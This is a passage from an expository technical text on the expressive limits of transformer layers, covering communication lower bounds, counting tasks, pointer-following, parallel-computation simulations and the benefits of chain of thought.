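In a Markov process of order k, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols. If these probabilities are unknown, a model can estimate them from the sequence by finding earlier occurrences of the last k symbols and counting what followed. For k = 1 and the sequence A B A C A B A, the earlier As were followed by B, C and B, so the estimate is 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. This resembles the induction heads task, except that the model averages over all earlier matches instead of taking the most recent one.

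Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, reduce disjointness to this task. The input repeats a block of three symbols: a 2, one of Alice's bits and one of Bob's bits. It ends with 2, 1. Earlier places where a 1 follows a 2 are those where Alice's bit is 1, and the next symbol there is Bob's bit. The estimated probability of a 1 is therefore the number of shared elements divided by the size of Alice's set, and it is zero exactly when the sets are disjoint. (The paper divides by the size of Bob's set, a slip that does not affect the proof. It also states the theorem for 3-grams, although the input only uses contexts of two symbols.)

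The theorem requires 2pH + Dp + 2 to be at least n/3, where D is the model dimension. This sum is close to the usual product because D is about H times d. With 12 heads, D = 768 and p = 16, the left side is 12,674, so the layer fails once the sequence is longer than about 38,000 symbols.

However, the theorem requires each estimate to be accurate to within 1/(3n). For 38,000 symbols, that is less than 0.00001, far stricter than any practical model needs. Sanford and colleagues' input for induction heads gives a bound that tolerates much larger errors. Its question mark occurs only once before the end, so the correct estimate gives probability 1 to Alice's bit, and any layer whose estimates are off by less than 1/2 reveals that bit. One layer therefore needs a size product proportional to n, even for order 1 and errors just under 1/2.

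For order 1, two layers with one head each are enough, with an embedding dimension of 3V + 2 and no MLP. They work like the two layers for induction heads but without the position bonus, so the second head divides its weight evenly among all earlier matches.

Higher orders are harder because the second layer must compare whole contexts. One solution uses k heads in the first layer, each copying the symbol at a different distance. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that two-layer models without MLPs need at least k − 2 heads in the first layer, assuming that layer attends by position alone and the second layer must pick out exactly the matching contexts.

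MLPs and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, remove this requirement. A single head can store the last k symbols in one vector by giving them weights of 1, 3, 9 and so on, starting with the most recent. For two symbols A and B and k = 2, the context "A then B" becomes (3, 1), since A has weight 3 and B has weight 1. The table compares this vector with all four contexts.

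| Earlier context | Vector | Dot product with (3, 1) | After scaling both vectors to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then A | (4, 0) | 12 | 0.95 |
| A then B | (3, 1) | 10 | 1.00 |
| B then A | (1, 3) | 6 | 0.60 |
| B then B | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.32 |

Without the scaling, the head would give more weight to the wrong context. Rajaraman and colleagues use this code to handle any order with three layers and one head per layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers, again with one head each.

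Higher precision partly replaces the extra heads. Two scaled contexts can differ by as little as about 3⁻ᵏ, so both constructions use on the order of log n + k bits per number.

### Which lookups depend on each other

One layer can run many lookups at once, one per head, if the reading token already holds all of their keys. In the tasks below, however, the second step needs the result of the first. The sizes omit constant factors.

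| Task | First step | Second step | Size product, one layer | Size product, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | copy the previous token | find the copy that matches | n | log n |
| Composition on m elements | look up g(x) | look up f(g(x)) | m log m | log m |
| Equality | copy the partner token | look for a mismatch | n | (log n)² |

For the two lookup tasks, the communication required in one layer is the number of possible keys for the second lookup times the number of bits in each answer. For induction heads, the earlier question mark could be in any of (n − 1)/2 places, with one bit after each. In composition, g(x) can be any of m elements, and each value of f takes log₂ m bits. If g could take only four known values, one layer would be enough for any m, because four heads could look up f at those values in parallel, a fifth could look up g(x), and the MLP could choose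 the right answer. The second layer is necessary only when there are too many possible keys to look up the answers for all of them in parallel.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi apply the same count to graphs. The prompt lists M directed edges, each as a source token followed by a target token, and ends with a node that has exactly one outgoing edge. The model must output that edge's target.

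The proof is the same as for induction heads, with the sources as Bob's tokens and the targets as Alice's. It shows that one layer needs a size product proportional to M. Here, however, no edge may appear twice, so Ma and Sojoudi give each edge its own cell in a square grid. The source encodes the row, and the target encodes the column and Alice's bit. With 1,000 nodes, the grid fits 110,889 edges, and the required size product grows with the square of the number of nodes.

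Two layers can carry out a full depth-first search, which follows edges to a dead end and then backs up to try another branch. Their size product is of order N log N for N nodes. The first layer copies each source into its target's token. Any model that does this search needs at least about N bits to keep track of which nodes it has visited.

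## Counting tokens when the vocabulary is larger than the embedding

GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and an embedding dimension of 128 per head. If d had to grow in proportion to the vocabulary size V, heads like these would be far too small. Yehudai and colleagues study this question with two counting tasks:

- In query count, the output is the number of times the last token occurs in the input.
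- In most frequent element, the output is the number of times the most common token occurs.

For the input A A A B C B, the query count is 2 because the last token, B, occurs twice. The answer for most frequent element is 3 because A occurs three times.

For a single-layer transformer to find the most frequent element, the product of its size parameters must be at least of order min(V, n). The query count task needs only a small transformer, and two small layers can solve both tasks. The embedding therefore does not have to grow with the vocabulary, except in a one-layer model that must compare the counts of many tokens.

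### Most frequent element in one layer

Yehudai and colleagues prove their lower bound with the filler tokens from the earlier example about repeated tokens. The proof is simpler if the two sets have a fixed size, because Alice and Bob can then write their elements directly. Suppose each holds k of the numbers from 1 to 2k. With k = 3, Alice's set {1, 3, 4} and Bob's set {2, 4, 6} become the sequence 1 3 4 2 4 6, followed by a reading token that both know. Neither party writes a number twice, so the top count is 2 if the sets share an element, as these share 4, and 1 if they do not.

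The crossing argument still works for sets of a fixed size. If S and T are two different sets of k numbers, S contains some number that T lacks, so S always meets the complement of T. Every set therefore needs its own transcript, and simulating the layer takes H(d + 1)p bits, so

$$H(d+1)p\;\ge\;\log_2\binom{2k}{k}$$

The right-hand side is only slightly less than 2k. For k = 3 there are 20 sets, which require 5 bits, and for k = 250 the bound is 496 bits. The layer with 12 heads, d = 64 and p = 16 delivers 12,480 bits, so it must fail on some input of about 12,500 tokens from a vocabulary of the same size. Razborov's hard inputs for disjointness also use sets of a fixed size, so a layer that delivers far fewer bits than the bound requires errs on a constant fraction of those inputs.

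The encoding needs 2k + 1 tokens and 2k + 1 different symbols, so the smaller of V and n limits k. Yehudai and colleagues call this minimum the effective dictionary size. If the input has 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 gives the same bound as a vocabulary of 1,000, because the input can contain at most 1,000 different tokens. If the input is much longer than the vocabulary, Alice and Bob can fill the extra positions with equally many copies of each number, which raises all the counts by the same amount.

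The theorem bounds the size product, so it sets no threshold at d = V. With 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, d could be nearly 200 times smaller than V before the layer's size product falls below the bound.

### The histogram solution

The value d = V comes from one construction. Token number i gets a vector with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, and the head gives all tokens equal weight. Its output is the count of each token divided by n. For A A A B C B, it is (3/6, 2/6, 1/6).

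In the most-frequent-element task, the final MLP finds the largest coordinate, using on the order of V² units in one hidden layer. This construction uses d = V and about log n bits of precision, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about log n when the input is longer than the vocabulary. In the query-count task, the MLP also needs the last token as input. Yehudai and colleagues use V more coordinates to pass that token through the residual connection, and the MLP then needs one unit per vocabulary entry.

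The head averages, so it returns proportions rather than counts. The inputs A B and A B A B therefore produce the same output, and a model that handles several lengths needs information such as position to tell them apart.

If V is larger than d, the token vectors cannot all be orthogonal. For unit vectors, the Welch bound (1974) implies that when V is at least 2d, some pair has a dot product of at least 1/√(2d − 1) in absolute value. Suppose an input of n tokens is half one token from this pair and half the other. The dot product of the histogram with the last token's vector then miscounts that token by at least n/(2√(2d − 1)). Yehudai and colleagues set n = d and obtain an error of at least 0.25√n. For a fixed d, the error grows in proportion to n. With d = 64, V = 128 and 1,000 tokens, the result can be off by 44 when the true count is 500.

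This bound covers only models that read the histogram with a dot product. An MLP of unlimited size can recover the complete histogram from a single coordinate if token i has the value (n + 1)ⁱ, because the sum of these values over the input is a number in base n + 1 whose digits are the counts. Storing that sum takes about V log₂ n bits, so even with d = 1 the size product still grows with V, as the bound for most frequent element requires.

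### Query count with a small embedding

In query count, the last token identifies the token to count, so the head has to convey only one number. Yehudai and colleagues' second construction, CountAttend, works for every d and V. The last token attends only to the tokens identical to it, including itself. If there are c such tokens, each gets a weight of 1/c. An extra coordinate marks the last position, so the head's output in this coordinate is 1/c. The final MLP inverts this number to get c.

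Yehudai and colleagues build the inversion from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They use four units for each possible count, 4n in total, and argue that an MLP with one hidden layer always needs a number of units proportional to n. If so, such an MLP of fixed size could not count in long inputs.

The proof of this lower bound contains a mistake. An MLP of this kind computes a function made of straight pieces, and each unit adds at most one bend. The proof requires a bend between 1/k and 1/(k − 3) for every k, on the grounds that a single straight piece would be off by more than 1/2. But at k = 100, a straight line between those two points of the curve is off by only about 0.02. In general, the line that joins counts k and l is too high by at most (√k − √l)². The pieces can therefore join consecutive square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). Each piece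 is then at most 1 too high, so lowering them all by 1/2 leaves an error of at most 1/2, and slightly shorter pieces reduce it further. On the order of √n units are enough, which for a million tokens means thousands of units instead of millions.

A blank token at the start of the input makes the inversion unnecessary. As in the construction for Match2, the blank token has value 0 and all other tokens have value 1. The blank token's score gives it W times the weight of a matching token, so the head returns c/(W + c). If W is much larger than c, this is nearly c/W, and multiplying by W recovers the count. With W = 4n², the error is below 1/4. For n = 100, W is 40,000, so a count of 7 comes out as 6.999 and a count of 100 as 99.75. The numbers need somewhat more than 2 log₂ n bits, and the MLP does not have to grow with n.

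The embedding dimension affects only how much the head must scale up its scores. Suppose token vectors have length 1 and the dot product of any two different ones is at most J. Yehudai and colleagues show that multiplying the scores by ln(2n)/(1 − J) is enough to keep the other tokens from disturbing the count. The table gives this factor for 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

| d | Token vectors | Largest dot product J | Factor |
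|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | evenly spaced on a circle | 0.999999992 | 960 million |
| 16 | all combinations of 16 signs | 0.875 | 61 |
| 64 | an error-correcting code with 65,536 words | 0.25 | 10 |
| 50,000 | one coordinate per token | 0 | 7.6 |

Two dimensions are impractical, but 16 are enough for a moderate factor. Increasing d from 64 to 50,000 hardly helps. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million only about doubles each factor.

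Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) prove in *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* that a similar size, d = ⌈log₂(V + 1)⌉ + 2, is enough for a harder version of the task, in which the model must output the count of every token at that token's position. For their vocabulary of 32, this gives d = 8. In small trained models, they distinguish relation-based counting, which compares tokens through attention much as CountAttend does, from inventory-based counting, which depends on the feed-forward layer encoding the whole alphabet, like the MLP in the histogram solution. Vocabulary size affects inventory-based counting much more.

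### Two layers find the most frequent element

Yehudai and colleagues suggest using two layers to avoid the wide MLP in the histogram solution. In the first layer, every token computes its own query count. In the second, a head uses softmax to pick out the largest count.

This also works when d is far below V, because the first layer can compute each token's count with the small construction above. For the sequence 1 3 4 2 4 6 with causal attention, the counts after the first layer are 1 1 1 1 2 1. Each count covers only the tokens up to that position, but the count at a number's last occurrence includes all of its occurrences, so the largest running count is still the right answer. The second layer's scores are the counts times a factor of ln(2n²) or slightly more. For 1,000 tokens, a factor of 15 is enough to keep the output within 1/2 of the maximum.

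Two layers can find the most frequent element with an embedding dimension of order log V and a precision of order log n. The lower bound does not apply because the first layer has already combined information from Alice's 4 and Bob's 4. Using the two constructions of Yehudai and colleagues together in this way refutes the conjecture, made in the 2024 version of their paper, that two layers would also fail when d is below V.

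### Crowded embeddings and large weights

Yehudai and colleagues' 2026 version adds a bound on the size of the weights that holds at any depth and does not involve communication. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most Kd. A network with a large K must have large weights somewhere.

Take the two tokens u and v whose vectors are closest together, at distance ε. Compare an input of n copies of u with an input of n/2 copies of u and n/2 of v. The top count is n in one case and n/2 in the other, but the two inputs, as lists of vectors, are only ε√(n/2) apart. Therefore

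$$K\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt{n/2}}{\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon\le\frac{2R}{V^{1/d}-1}$$

where R is the greatest length a token vector may have. The limit on ε comes from packing: if V vectors in a ball are all at least ε apart, small balls around them cannot overlap and must fit into a slightly larger ball. The same two inputs prove the bound for query count if both end in u.

The bound on K thus grows with V^(1/d). This quantity grows without limit as V grows with d fixed, and approaches 1 as d grows with V fixed. Yehudai and colleagues mistakenly remark that it approaches 1 as V grows. The table illustrates the bound for a vocabulary of 50,000.

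| d | V^(1/d) | Upper limit on the smallest distance between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 224 | 0.009R |
| 4 | 15 | 0.14R |
| 8 | 3.9 | 0.70R |
| 16 | 1.97 | 2.07R |
| 64 | 1.18 | 10.9R |

Two vectors of length at most R are at most 2R apart, so the last two rows impose no restriction. Packing forces tokens together only if V^(1/d) is above 2, or equivalently if d is below log₂ V, which is about 16 here. This matches the factors for CountAttend, which are enormous in very few dimensions and harmless from about 16 onwards.

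For larger d, Yehudai and colleagues use the Welch bound instead. At d = 64 and V = 50,000, it limits the distance between the closest pair of vectors to 1.32R, compared with about 1.41R for orthogonal vectors, which raises the minimum K by 7 per cent. The error-correcting code in the earlier table keeps its 65,536 vectors at least 1.22R apart, so no argument based on the closest pair could raise the minimum K by more than about 15 per cent. Most of the required K comes from the factor √n, which does not depend on the vocabulary. Even a function that only adds n numbers has K = √n.

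In the abstract of the published version, Yehudai and colleagues describe a sharp theoretical phase transition at V = d, beyond which the weights must scale polynomially. The exponent is 1/d, which is very small for any realistic head. The histogram solution changes abruptly at V = d, but the communication and weight bounds do not.

### Transformers trained from scratch

Yehudai and colleagues trained small causal transformers with d of 16, 32 and 64 on inputs of 50 to 200 tokens, from vocabularies of 16 to 512. Each model saw about 1.5 million random sequences in 3,000 training steps. They measured the normalised error (the average error divided by the expected count) and reported a strict drop in performance at the theoretical threshold.

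The theorem cannot explain such a drop. For inputs of up to 200 tokens, the communication argument gives a lower bound of at most about 200 bits on what a layer must deliver, and a single head with d = 16 delivers 544 bits at 32-bit precision. The theorem also concerns finding the most frequent element with one layer, whereas query count has a small solution at every vocabulary size tested.

Interference between token vectors could still make learning harder, but probably gradually as the vocabulary grows. For d = 64, the Welch bound on the largest dot product rises from 0 at V = 64 to 0.016 at V = 65, 0.089 at V = 128 and 0.117 at V = 512, and it never exceeds 0.125.

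The normalised error also changes with the vocabulary for reasons unrelated to the embedding. In these data, the queried token always occurs once, plus about n/V more times by chance. At n = 200, a model that always gives the best single guess has a normalised error of about 0.20 at V = 16, 0.33 at V = 64 and 0.39 at V = 256. The error falls to 0.28 at V = 512, where most counts are 1 or 2. A model that learned nothing would therefore seem to get worse as V grows over most of the tested range, at the same rate for every d.

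On the most-frequent-element task, the models had three layers and three heads and took 50 tokens as input. They barely beat random guessing even at V = 16, where d is at least as large as V and the histogram solution is available. Adding heads and layers did not help. The models were large enough to represent a solution, but training did not find one.

The 2024 version of the paper used a different set-up, with two layers, four heads and 100,000 training steps on a similar total number of sequences. Yehudai and colleagues recorded the vocabulary size at which accuracy fell below 80 per cent. For both tasks, this size grew roughly in proportion to d for d between 8 and 128. This is the best evidence that the embedding dimension matters in training. It does not establish a sharp threshold, because accuracy that declined smoothly would also fall below 80 per cent at some point. The input length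 was also ten times the vocabulary size, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. These models did learn most frequent element, which suggests that the later failure was due in large part to the shorter training schedule.

In another experiment, Yehudai and colleagues tested query count on tokens that never occurred in training. Ordinary models failed completely, as one would expect, because the embedding of an unseen token is untrained noise. Models that used fixed random vectors as embeddings, or treated each token as a number on a line, had an absolute error that stayed flat as the vocabulary grew. This fits the small constructions, which need only that different tokens have different enough vectors. (Counts also become smaller in larger vocabularies, which keeps absolute errors low.)

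### Counting in language models

Yehudai and colleagues also tested four instruction-tuned models from 2024, with between 2 and 4 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini. The prompt gave an array of numbers and asked how often one of them appeared, to be answered immediately with a single number. The arrays had 5 to 30 entries but only 2, 4 or 8 different values (V). The models' embedding dimensions are above 2,000, hundreds of times larger than V, so the errors cannot come from a vocabulary larger than the embedding.

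Gemma's errors grew with the length of the array even when it reasoned step by step. In some answers, it wrote a Python program and then made up the output, giving 10 when the true count was 11. In others, it went through the array item by item but lost its place and counted a 2 that was not there.

The 2024 version used Gemini 1.5 for a better-controlled comparison of vocabulary sizes. The array contained V different numbers, each about ten times, and a control array of the same length contained only two different numbers. Errors grew with V and were larger than in the control. Many different tokens therefore make counting harder for the model, but its dimension is unpublished, so the experiment does not show that crowding is the reason.

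Newer and larger models also miscount when the vocabulary is as small as possible. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models how many identical items a list contained, with a delimiter between the items. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from 2026, reached 317. Turning reasoning on left the median unchanged across 77 pairs of configurations. A count of 627 fits in ten bits, and there is no crowding with two kinds of token, so neither argument about embedding size can explain these limits.

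Four studies that look inside models suggest that models often count correctly but fail to turn the count into an answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gave Qwen3-8B passages that mentioned cats and other animals and asked how many cats there were. A linear probe (a linear function fitted to a layer's activations) recovered the count almost perfectly. But the direction that encodes the count is nearly orthogonal to the vectors the output layer uses to score the digits. When Garcia restricted the answer to single digits, the model was right 13.7 per cent of the time. Retraining only the nine digit vectors raised this to 60.7 per cent, but the retrained model still produced no correct answers when it generated text freely.

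Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, examined two of the models in Yehudai and colleagues' test. When asked how often "apple" occurs in a list of ten apples, Qwen 2.5 3B answers correctly and Llama 3.2 3B answers 14. Probes recover the correct count from Llama's first layers onward, but an MLP near the end of the network writes the wrong one. Llama answers correctly if commas separate the words. Venkatesh also found that the token at the start of the input receives the most attention in every layer. The blank-token construction needs a similar pattern, but this similarity does not show that the models count that way.

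The apple prompts do not show whether Llama has counted, because each extra apple also makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that reads the position of the last token would do just as well. Garcia's passages avoid this problem by varying the length and the number of other animals independently of the count.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true length in 85 to 96 per cent of cases. Qwen 2.5 32B tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones, while Llama 3.1 70B almost always answered too low. All seven models were more accurate on lists of random strings than on lists of common English words, although the strings contained about four times as many tokens per item. If too small an embedding caused the errors, the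 models would probably fail in more similar ways.

For longer lists, the count seems to degrade. In six open-weight models, Dai and Fan found that past a model's counting capacity, no layer they probed held the exact number. The early layers still tracked it roughly, and the count read from the last layer fell as the true count rose. Rounding in the attention average is an unlikely cause, because a half-precision number, with 11 significant bits, can distinguish 1/k from 1/(k + 1) up to a k of about 1,000, far beyond the median capacity of 50.

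## Lower bounds for more than one layer

Two small layers can solve induction heads, function composition, equality and most frequent element, all of which are hard for one layer. Chen and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of layers, some tasks are hard for transformers with causal attention. Their method is quite different from the one-layer argument. For full attention, the best lower bounds on depth assume an unproved conjecture about parallel computing, and proving similar bounds without it would settle long-standing open problems about circuits.

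### Why two parties are not enough

The two-party simulation stops giving a useful lower bound at the second layer. By then, every token may depend on both Alice's and Bob's inputs, so the two parties would have to simulate the first layer at all n tokens, which takes more communication than sending Alice's whole half of the input.

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that no protocol avoids this cost for every small two-layer transformer. However the n input bits are split evenly between Alice and Bob, each of her positions can be paired with one of his. Deciding whether the two bits agree in every pair is the equality problem, which requires Alice and Bob to exchange n/2 bits. Yet a two-layer transformer with two heads, and with d and p of order log n, can solve it using the earlier construction for equality, with the positions renumbered to match the pairing.

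The size product of this transformer is of order (log n)², so a protocol that covers all such transformers must use at least about n/(log n)² times as many bits as the size product. For a million tokens, that factor is roughly 2,500.

Allowing errors does not make the approach work. Equality is easy for randomised protocols, but disjointness is hard for them, and the same transformer design decides it too. Dividing the input unevenly does not help either. If Alice holds only k bits, comparing them with k of Bob's already takes k bits of communication, the same as sending Bob her whole input.

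### Layers as rounds of parallel computation

Massively parallel computation models data processing on many machines, as in MapReduce. The input is n words of about log n bits each, spread over the machines. Each machine has memory for s words, where s is n raised to a power below 1, such as √n. In each round, a machine can do any computation on its own memory, then sends and receives at most s words. The complexity of an algorithm is the number of rounds it takes.

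Many tasks take few rounds. To copy one word to n machines when s = √n, the first machine sends it to √n others, and each of those sends it to √n more, so two rounds are enough. Sorting also takes a constant number of rounds.

Deciding whether a graph is connected seems to take more rounds. In the one-versus-two-cycle problem, the input lists the edges of a graph on n nodes, which form either one cycle through all the nodes or two separate cycles of n/2 nodes. A natural method is to find, for every node, the node one step ahead, then two steps, then four and so on, which takes about log₂ n rounds. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is that every method needs a number of rounds proportional to log n, even with polynomially many machines, as long as s is at most n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε above 0. Sanford and colleagues point out that whether a faster method exists for connectivity is an open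 question.

A token resembles a machine in this model, with its vector as the memory and an attention layer as a round of messages. In their logarithmic-depth paper, Sanford and colleagues prove simulations in both directions:

- **From machines to transformers.** A protocol with R rounds becomes a transformer with R + 1 layers, about log log n heads per layer and d of order s⁴ log n. A head delivers the messages of a round by sparse averaging over the tokens that have a message for the receiver. Each message appears in several copies, so that the receiver can recover it from the average.
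- **From transformers to machines.** A transformer with L layers and Hd of order n^δ, for some δ below 1, becomes a protocol with a number of rounds proportional to L and slightly more memory than n^δ per machine. One machine per token computes the query, key and value, one machine per pair of tokens computes their score, and others add up the results. This takes about n² machines.

Constructing transformers from protocols is useful only if s is below about n^(1/4), because above that d exceeds n and a single layer could hold the entire input. Simulating transformers with protocols gives lower bounds on depth. If the conjecture is true, a transformer with Hd at most n^(1−ε) needs a number of layers proportional to log n to decide whether a graph is connected.

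### Following k pointers with log k layers

The k-hop task repeats the induction heads step k times. The first step starts at the last token and finds the token that followed its previous occurrence. Each later step does the same from the token just found, using only the part of the sequence before it. In the sequence D E C D B C A B A, the last A leads to B, then C, D and E.

This task does not need one layer per hop, because all tokens can follow their pointers at the same time. Once every token stores where its own pointer leads, each token can read the pointer stored at its target, which doubles the number of hops it has followed. The first layer copies the previous token, as in the induction heads construction, and the table shows the steps after that.

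| Token | After layer 2 (one hop) | After layer 3 (two hops) | After layer 4 (four hops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, position 4 | E, position 2 | none | none |
| C, position 6 | D, position 4 | E, position 2 | none |
| B, position 8 | C, position 6 | D, position 4 | none |
| A, position 9 | B, position 8 | C, position 6 | E, position 2 |

Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers of causal attention are enough for any k, with one head per layer and a constant embedding dimension.

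They also trained transformers with 500,000 to 5 million parameters on sequences of 100 tokens over four symbols, with k up to 16. Four layers handled k up to 4, five layers k up to 8 and six layers k up to 16, and the attention patterns resembled those in the construction. Training found a solution close to the theoretical one, although for short sequences and small k. In many of the one-layer experiments, by contrast, models failed well within the theoretical limits.

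The conjecture implies that a number of layers proportional to log k is also necessary, because the cycle problem can be turned into a k-hop task. The input is a graph whose 2k nodes form either one cycle or two cycles of k nodes each. Each edge gives two directed steps, u to v and v to u. Every node has two neighbours, so each step has one successor that continues around the cycle without turning back. After k moves, a walk is back at its starting step if there are two cycles, and on the opposite side of the cycle if there is only one.

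The pointers in the k-hop task lead only backwards, so the input needs k copies of the list of steps and their successors. Each copy has its own symbols, and its successors use the symbols of the copy before it. The whole input has about 8k² tokens, and the machines can write it out in a constant number of rounds. If a transformer with L layers and Hd at most k^(1−ε) solved the task, the machines could simulate it in a number of rounds proportional to L and tell one cycle from two. By the conjecture, telling them apart takes a number of rounds proportional to log k, so L must be at least proportional to log k.

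The encoding explains why Sanford and colleagues' version of the result limits k to about √n. It also explains why the limit on Hd depends on k rather than n, since the number of nodes determines how much memory a machine may have.

### A communication model with forgetful players

The two-party argument does not use the fact that, in causal attention, a token's vector never depends on later tokens. Chen and colleagues use this fact to avoid relying on the conjecture. In their autoregressive communication model, several players each hold a stretch of the prompt, and the protocol has one epoch per layer. In every epoch, each player shows everything they know to all players who hold earlier stretches, and this communication is not counted. Each earlier player replies with at most 2Hdp bits for every token that the later player holds. The later player keeps the replies, and the earlier players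 forget what they were shown.

The replies correspond to the partial sums in a layer. The layer computes a score from an earlier token's key and a later token's query, but the query does not change the earlier token's vector. A player near the end of the prompt can therefore receive information from every other player but cannot influence them. If that player holds only one token, they receive little information, at most 2Hdp bits from each of the other players per layer.

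To make a task hard in this model, put long tables first and the question last. In L-step composition, the prompt lists L tables z_L, …, z₁, from the longest to the shortest, then a starting value i₀, and finally a query w = (w₁, …, w_{L−1}) in a single token. The model must compute

$$i_1=z_1(i_0),\qquad i_{\ell+1}=z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\,i_\ell),$$

and output i_L. For L = 2, the prompt might list the jobs that many people held in each year, then the mothers of many people, then "John", then "1987". The question is what job John's mother had in 1987.

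The query makes the task difficult. Without it, the task would be much like k-hop, and the tokens could follow pointers in parallel. For example, the entry for John in the second list could look up his mother's job in the first list before the last token needed it. With the query, John's entry still comes before "1987", so it can't depend on the year and would have to collect her jobs for all years.

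Chen and colleagues prove that a causal transformer with L layers cannot solve L-step composition on prompts of n tokens if

$$Hdp\;\le\;n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

This lower bound holds for arbitrary MLPs, even if they differ between positions, and doesn't depend on any conjecture. It was the first such bound for more than one layer. It applies to models that must be right on every input, so it doesn't give a minimum error rate.

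### The proof for two layers

Suppose a two-layer model solves the task for L = 2. Four players hold the long table z₂, the short table z₁, the start and the query, respectively. Let B = 2Hdp, and let the query have W possible values. The short table has m entries and the long one has mW.

1. The query player receives B bits from the short table's player in the first layer. Over all W queries, these replies can form at most 2^(BW) patterns. Choose the pattern that the largest number of short tables produce. After the first layer, the query player cannot tell these short tables apart.
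2. From these tables, select T that together lead to many different results. Using S possible starts, they produce at least ST/64 different values of i₁. Such a selection exists as long as S is much larger than BW, since the fixed replies then say little about the S entries in question.
3. Fix all the replies from the long table's player in the same way, by choosing the most common pattern. The next table gives the number of bits that this takes.

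| Who receives the replies | Layer | What the replies vary with, besides the long table | Bits to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query player | 1 | query | BW |
| Query player | 2 | query and start | BWS |
| Start player | 1 and 2 | start and short table | 2BST |
| Short table's player (m tokens) | 1 and 2 | short table | 2BmT |

4. All the long tables that remain now lead to the same final answer on each input. But across the W queries and the ST/64 values of i₁, the correct answers cover WST/64 different entries of the long table. The remaining tables must therefore agree on all of these entries. If the bits in the table above add up to less than the content of those entries, two of the remaining tables differ in at least one of them, and the model is wrong for one of the two.

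The proof depends on the second row of the table. In the second layer, the query player shows what it learned in the first layer to the player holding the long table. This information is the same for all T short tables, so that player's replies cannot depend on which short table is in the prompt. If they could, the second row would be BWST bits, which is more than the entries contain in total, and there would be no contradiction.

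Chen and colleagues set K = (16Hdp)⁸ and use K⁴ queries, K⁸ starts, K selected short tables and K¹⁰ entries in each short table. The largest row is then BK¹², while the answers fix K¹³/64 entries. The prompt has about K¹⁴ = (16Hdp)¹¹² tokens.

For two layers, much smaller sizes satisfy the same inequalities. Up to constant factors, (Hdp)² queries, (Hdp)³ starts, Hdp selected short tables and (Hdp)⁴ entries per short table are enough. The prompt then has on the order of (Hdp)⁶ tokens, so two causal layers need a size product Hdp of about n^(1/6), which is a stronger bound than n^(1/256).

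### More layers and smaller exponents

For more layers, the proof repeats these steps by induction. After ℓ layers, it keeps a large set of possible contents for the earlier, longer tables and a smaller set for the rest of the prompt. Chen and colleagues call this pair an indistinguishable decomposition. For any choice from the smaller set, all contents in the large set have led to the same replies so far, so the players who hold the rest of the prompt cannot tell them apart. The choices in the smaller set must also produce many different values of the current intermediate result.

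To add a layer, the proof selects a few possible versions of the next table and moves them into the smaller set. The replies from the first ℓ layers are already fixed. In the new layer, the later players' questions cannot depend on which selected version is in the prompt, because those players have not yet been able to distinguish the versions. The proof therefore needs to fix only a small number of new bits, and most of the uncertainty about the longer tables remains. After L layers, the last token's answer is the same for all the remaining versions of the longest table, although the correct answers differ.

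Each step requires a table much longer than the one before, so the exponent shrinks quickly with L. The comparison table gives the theorem's exponent and the one that follows from the sizes in the proof.

| Layers | Exponent in the theorem | Exponent from the proof's sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 1/256 | 1/112 |
| 3 | 1/4,096 | 1/880 |

At L = 1, the task is to look up a value whose key is in the token before the reading token. The direct one-layer argument shows that this needs a size product of order n log n. For a million tokens, that is about 20 million bits, while the multi-layer theorem's bound, the sixteenth root of n, is 2.4. That theorem therefore describes how the required size grows with prompt length, and it constrains real models only at enormous prompt lengths.

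### Ways around the bound

L + 1 causal layers with one head each are enough for L-step composition, because the last token can fetch i₀, then i₁, and so on, one value per layer. Chen and colleagues write each table position in binary, followed by the same bits inverted. The dot product of two such codes is highest when they match and at least 1 lower otherwise, so a large scaling factor gives nearly all the attention weight to the right entry. The embedding dimension then grows only like a power of log n, which makes L-step composition exponentially harder for L layers than for L + 1.

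Full attention needs only about 2 log₂ L + 1 layers. Its first layer copies the query to every token, and the tokens can then follow pointers in parallel, as in the k-hop task. For L = 32, this takes 11 layers, while the causal solution takes 33. Causal attention gains the same advantage if the query comes at the start of the prompt, because every table entry can then attend to it. The lower bound therefore depends on the query coming at the end of the prompt.

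With chain of thought, a single layer is enough. The model first writes a token that contains i₀ and the query, then one that contains i₁ and the query, and so on. Each is a new reading token, whose query vector can depend on the latest result. This takes L intermediate tokens and L + 1 heads. Chen and colleagues describe their result as the first unconditional proof that chain of thought helps. Earlier arguments relied on conjectures about what small circuits cannot compute.

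Chain of thought is slower than depth at following many pointers. Sanford and colleagues prove that, to solve the k-hop task, one causal layer needs either at least k written tokens or a size product of order n/k⁶. The proof does not depend on the cycle conjecture. It uses a 2021 theorem by Assadi and N on pointer chasing, in which k players each hold one set of pointers and speak in a fixed order. The size bound weakens quickly as k grows. Ignoring constants, for a million tokens it is about 1,400 bits at three hops and one bit at ten.

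### Why full attention is harder to bound

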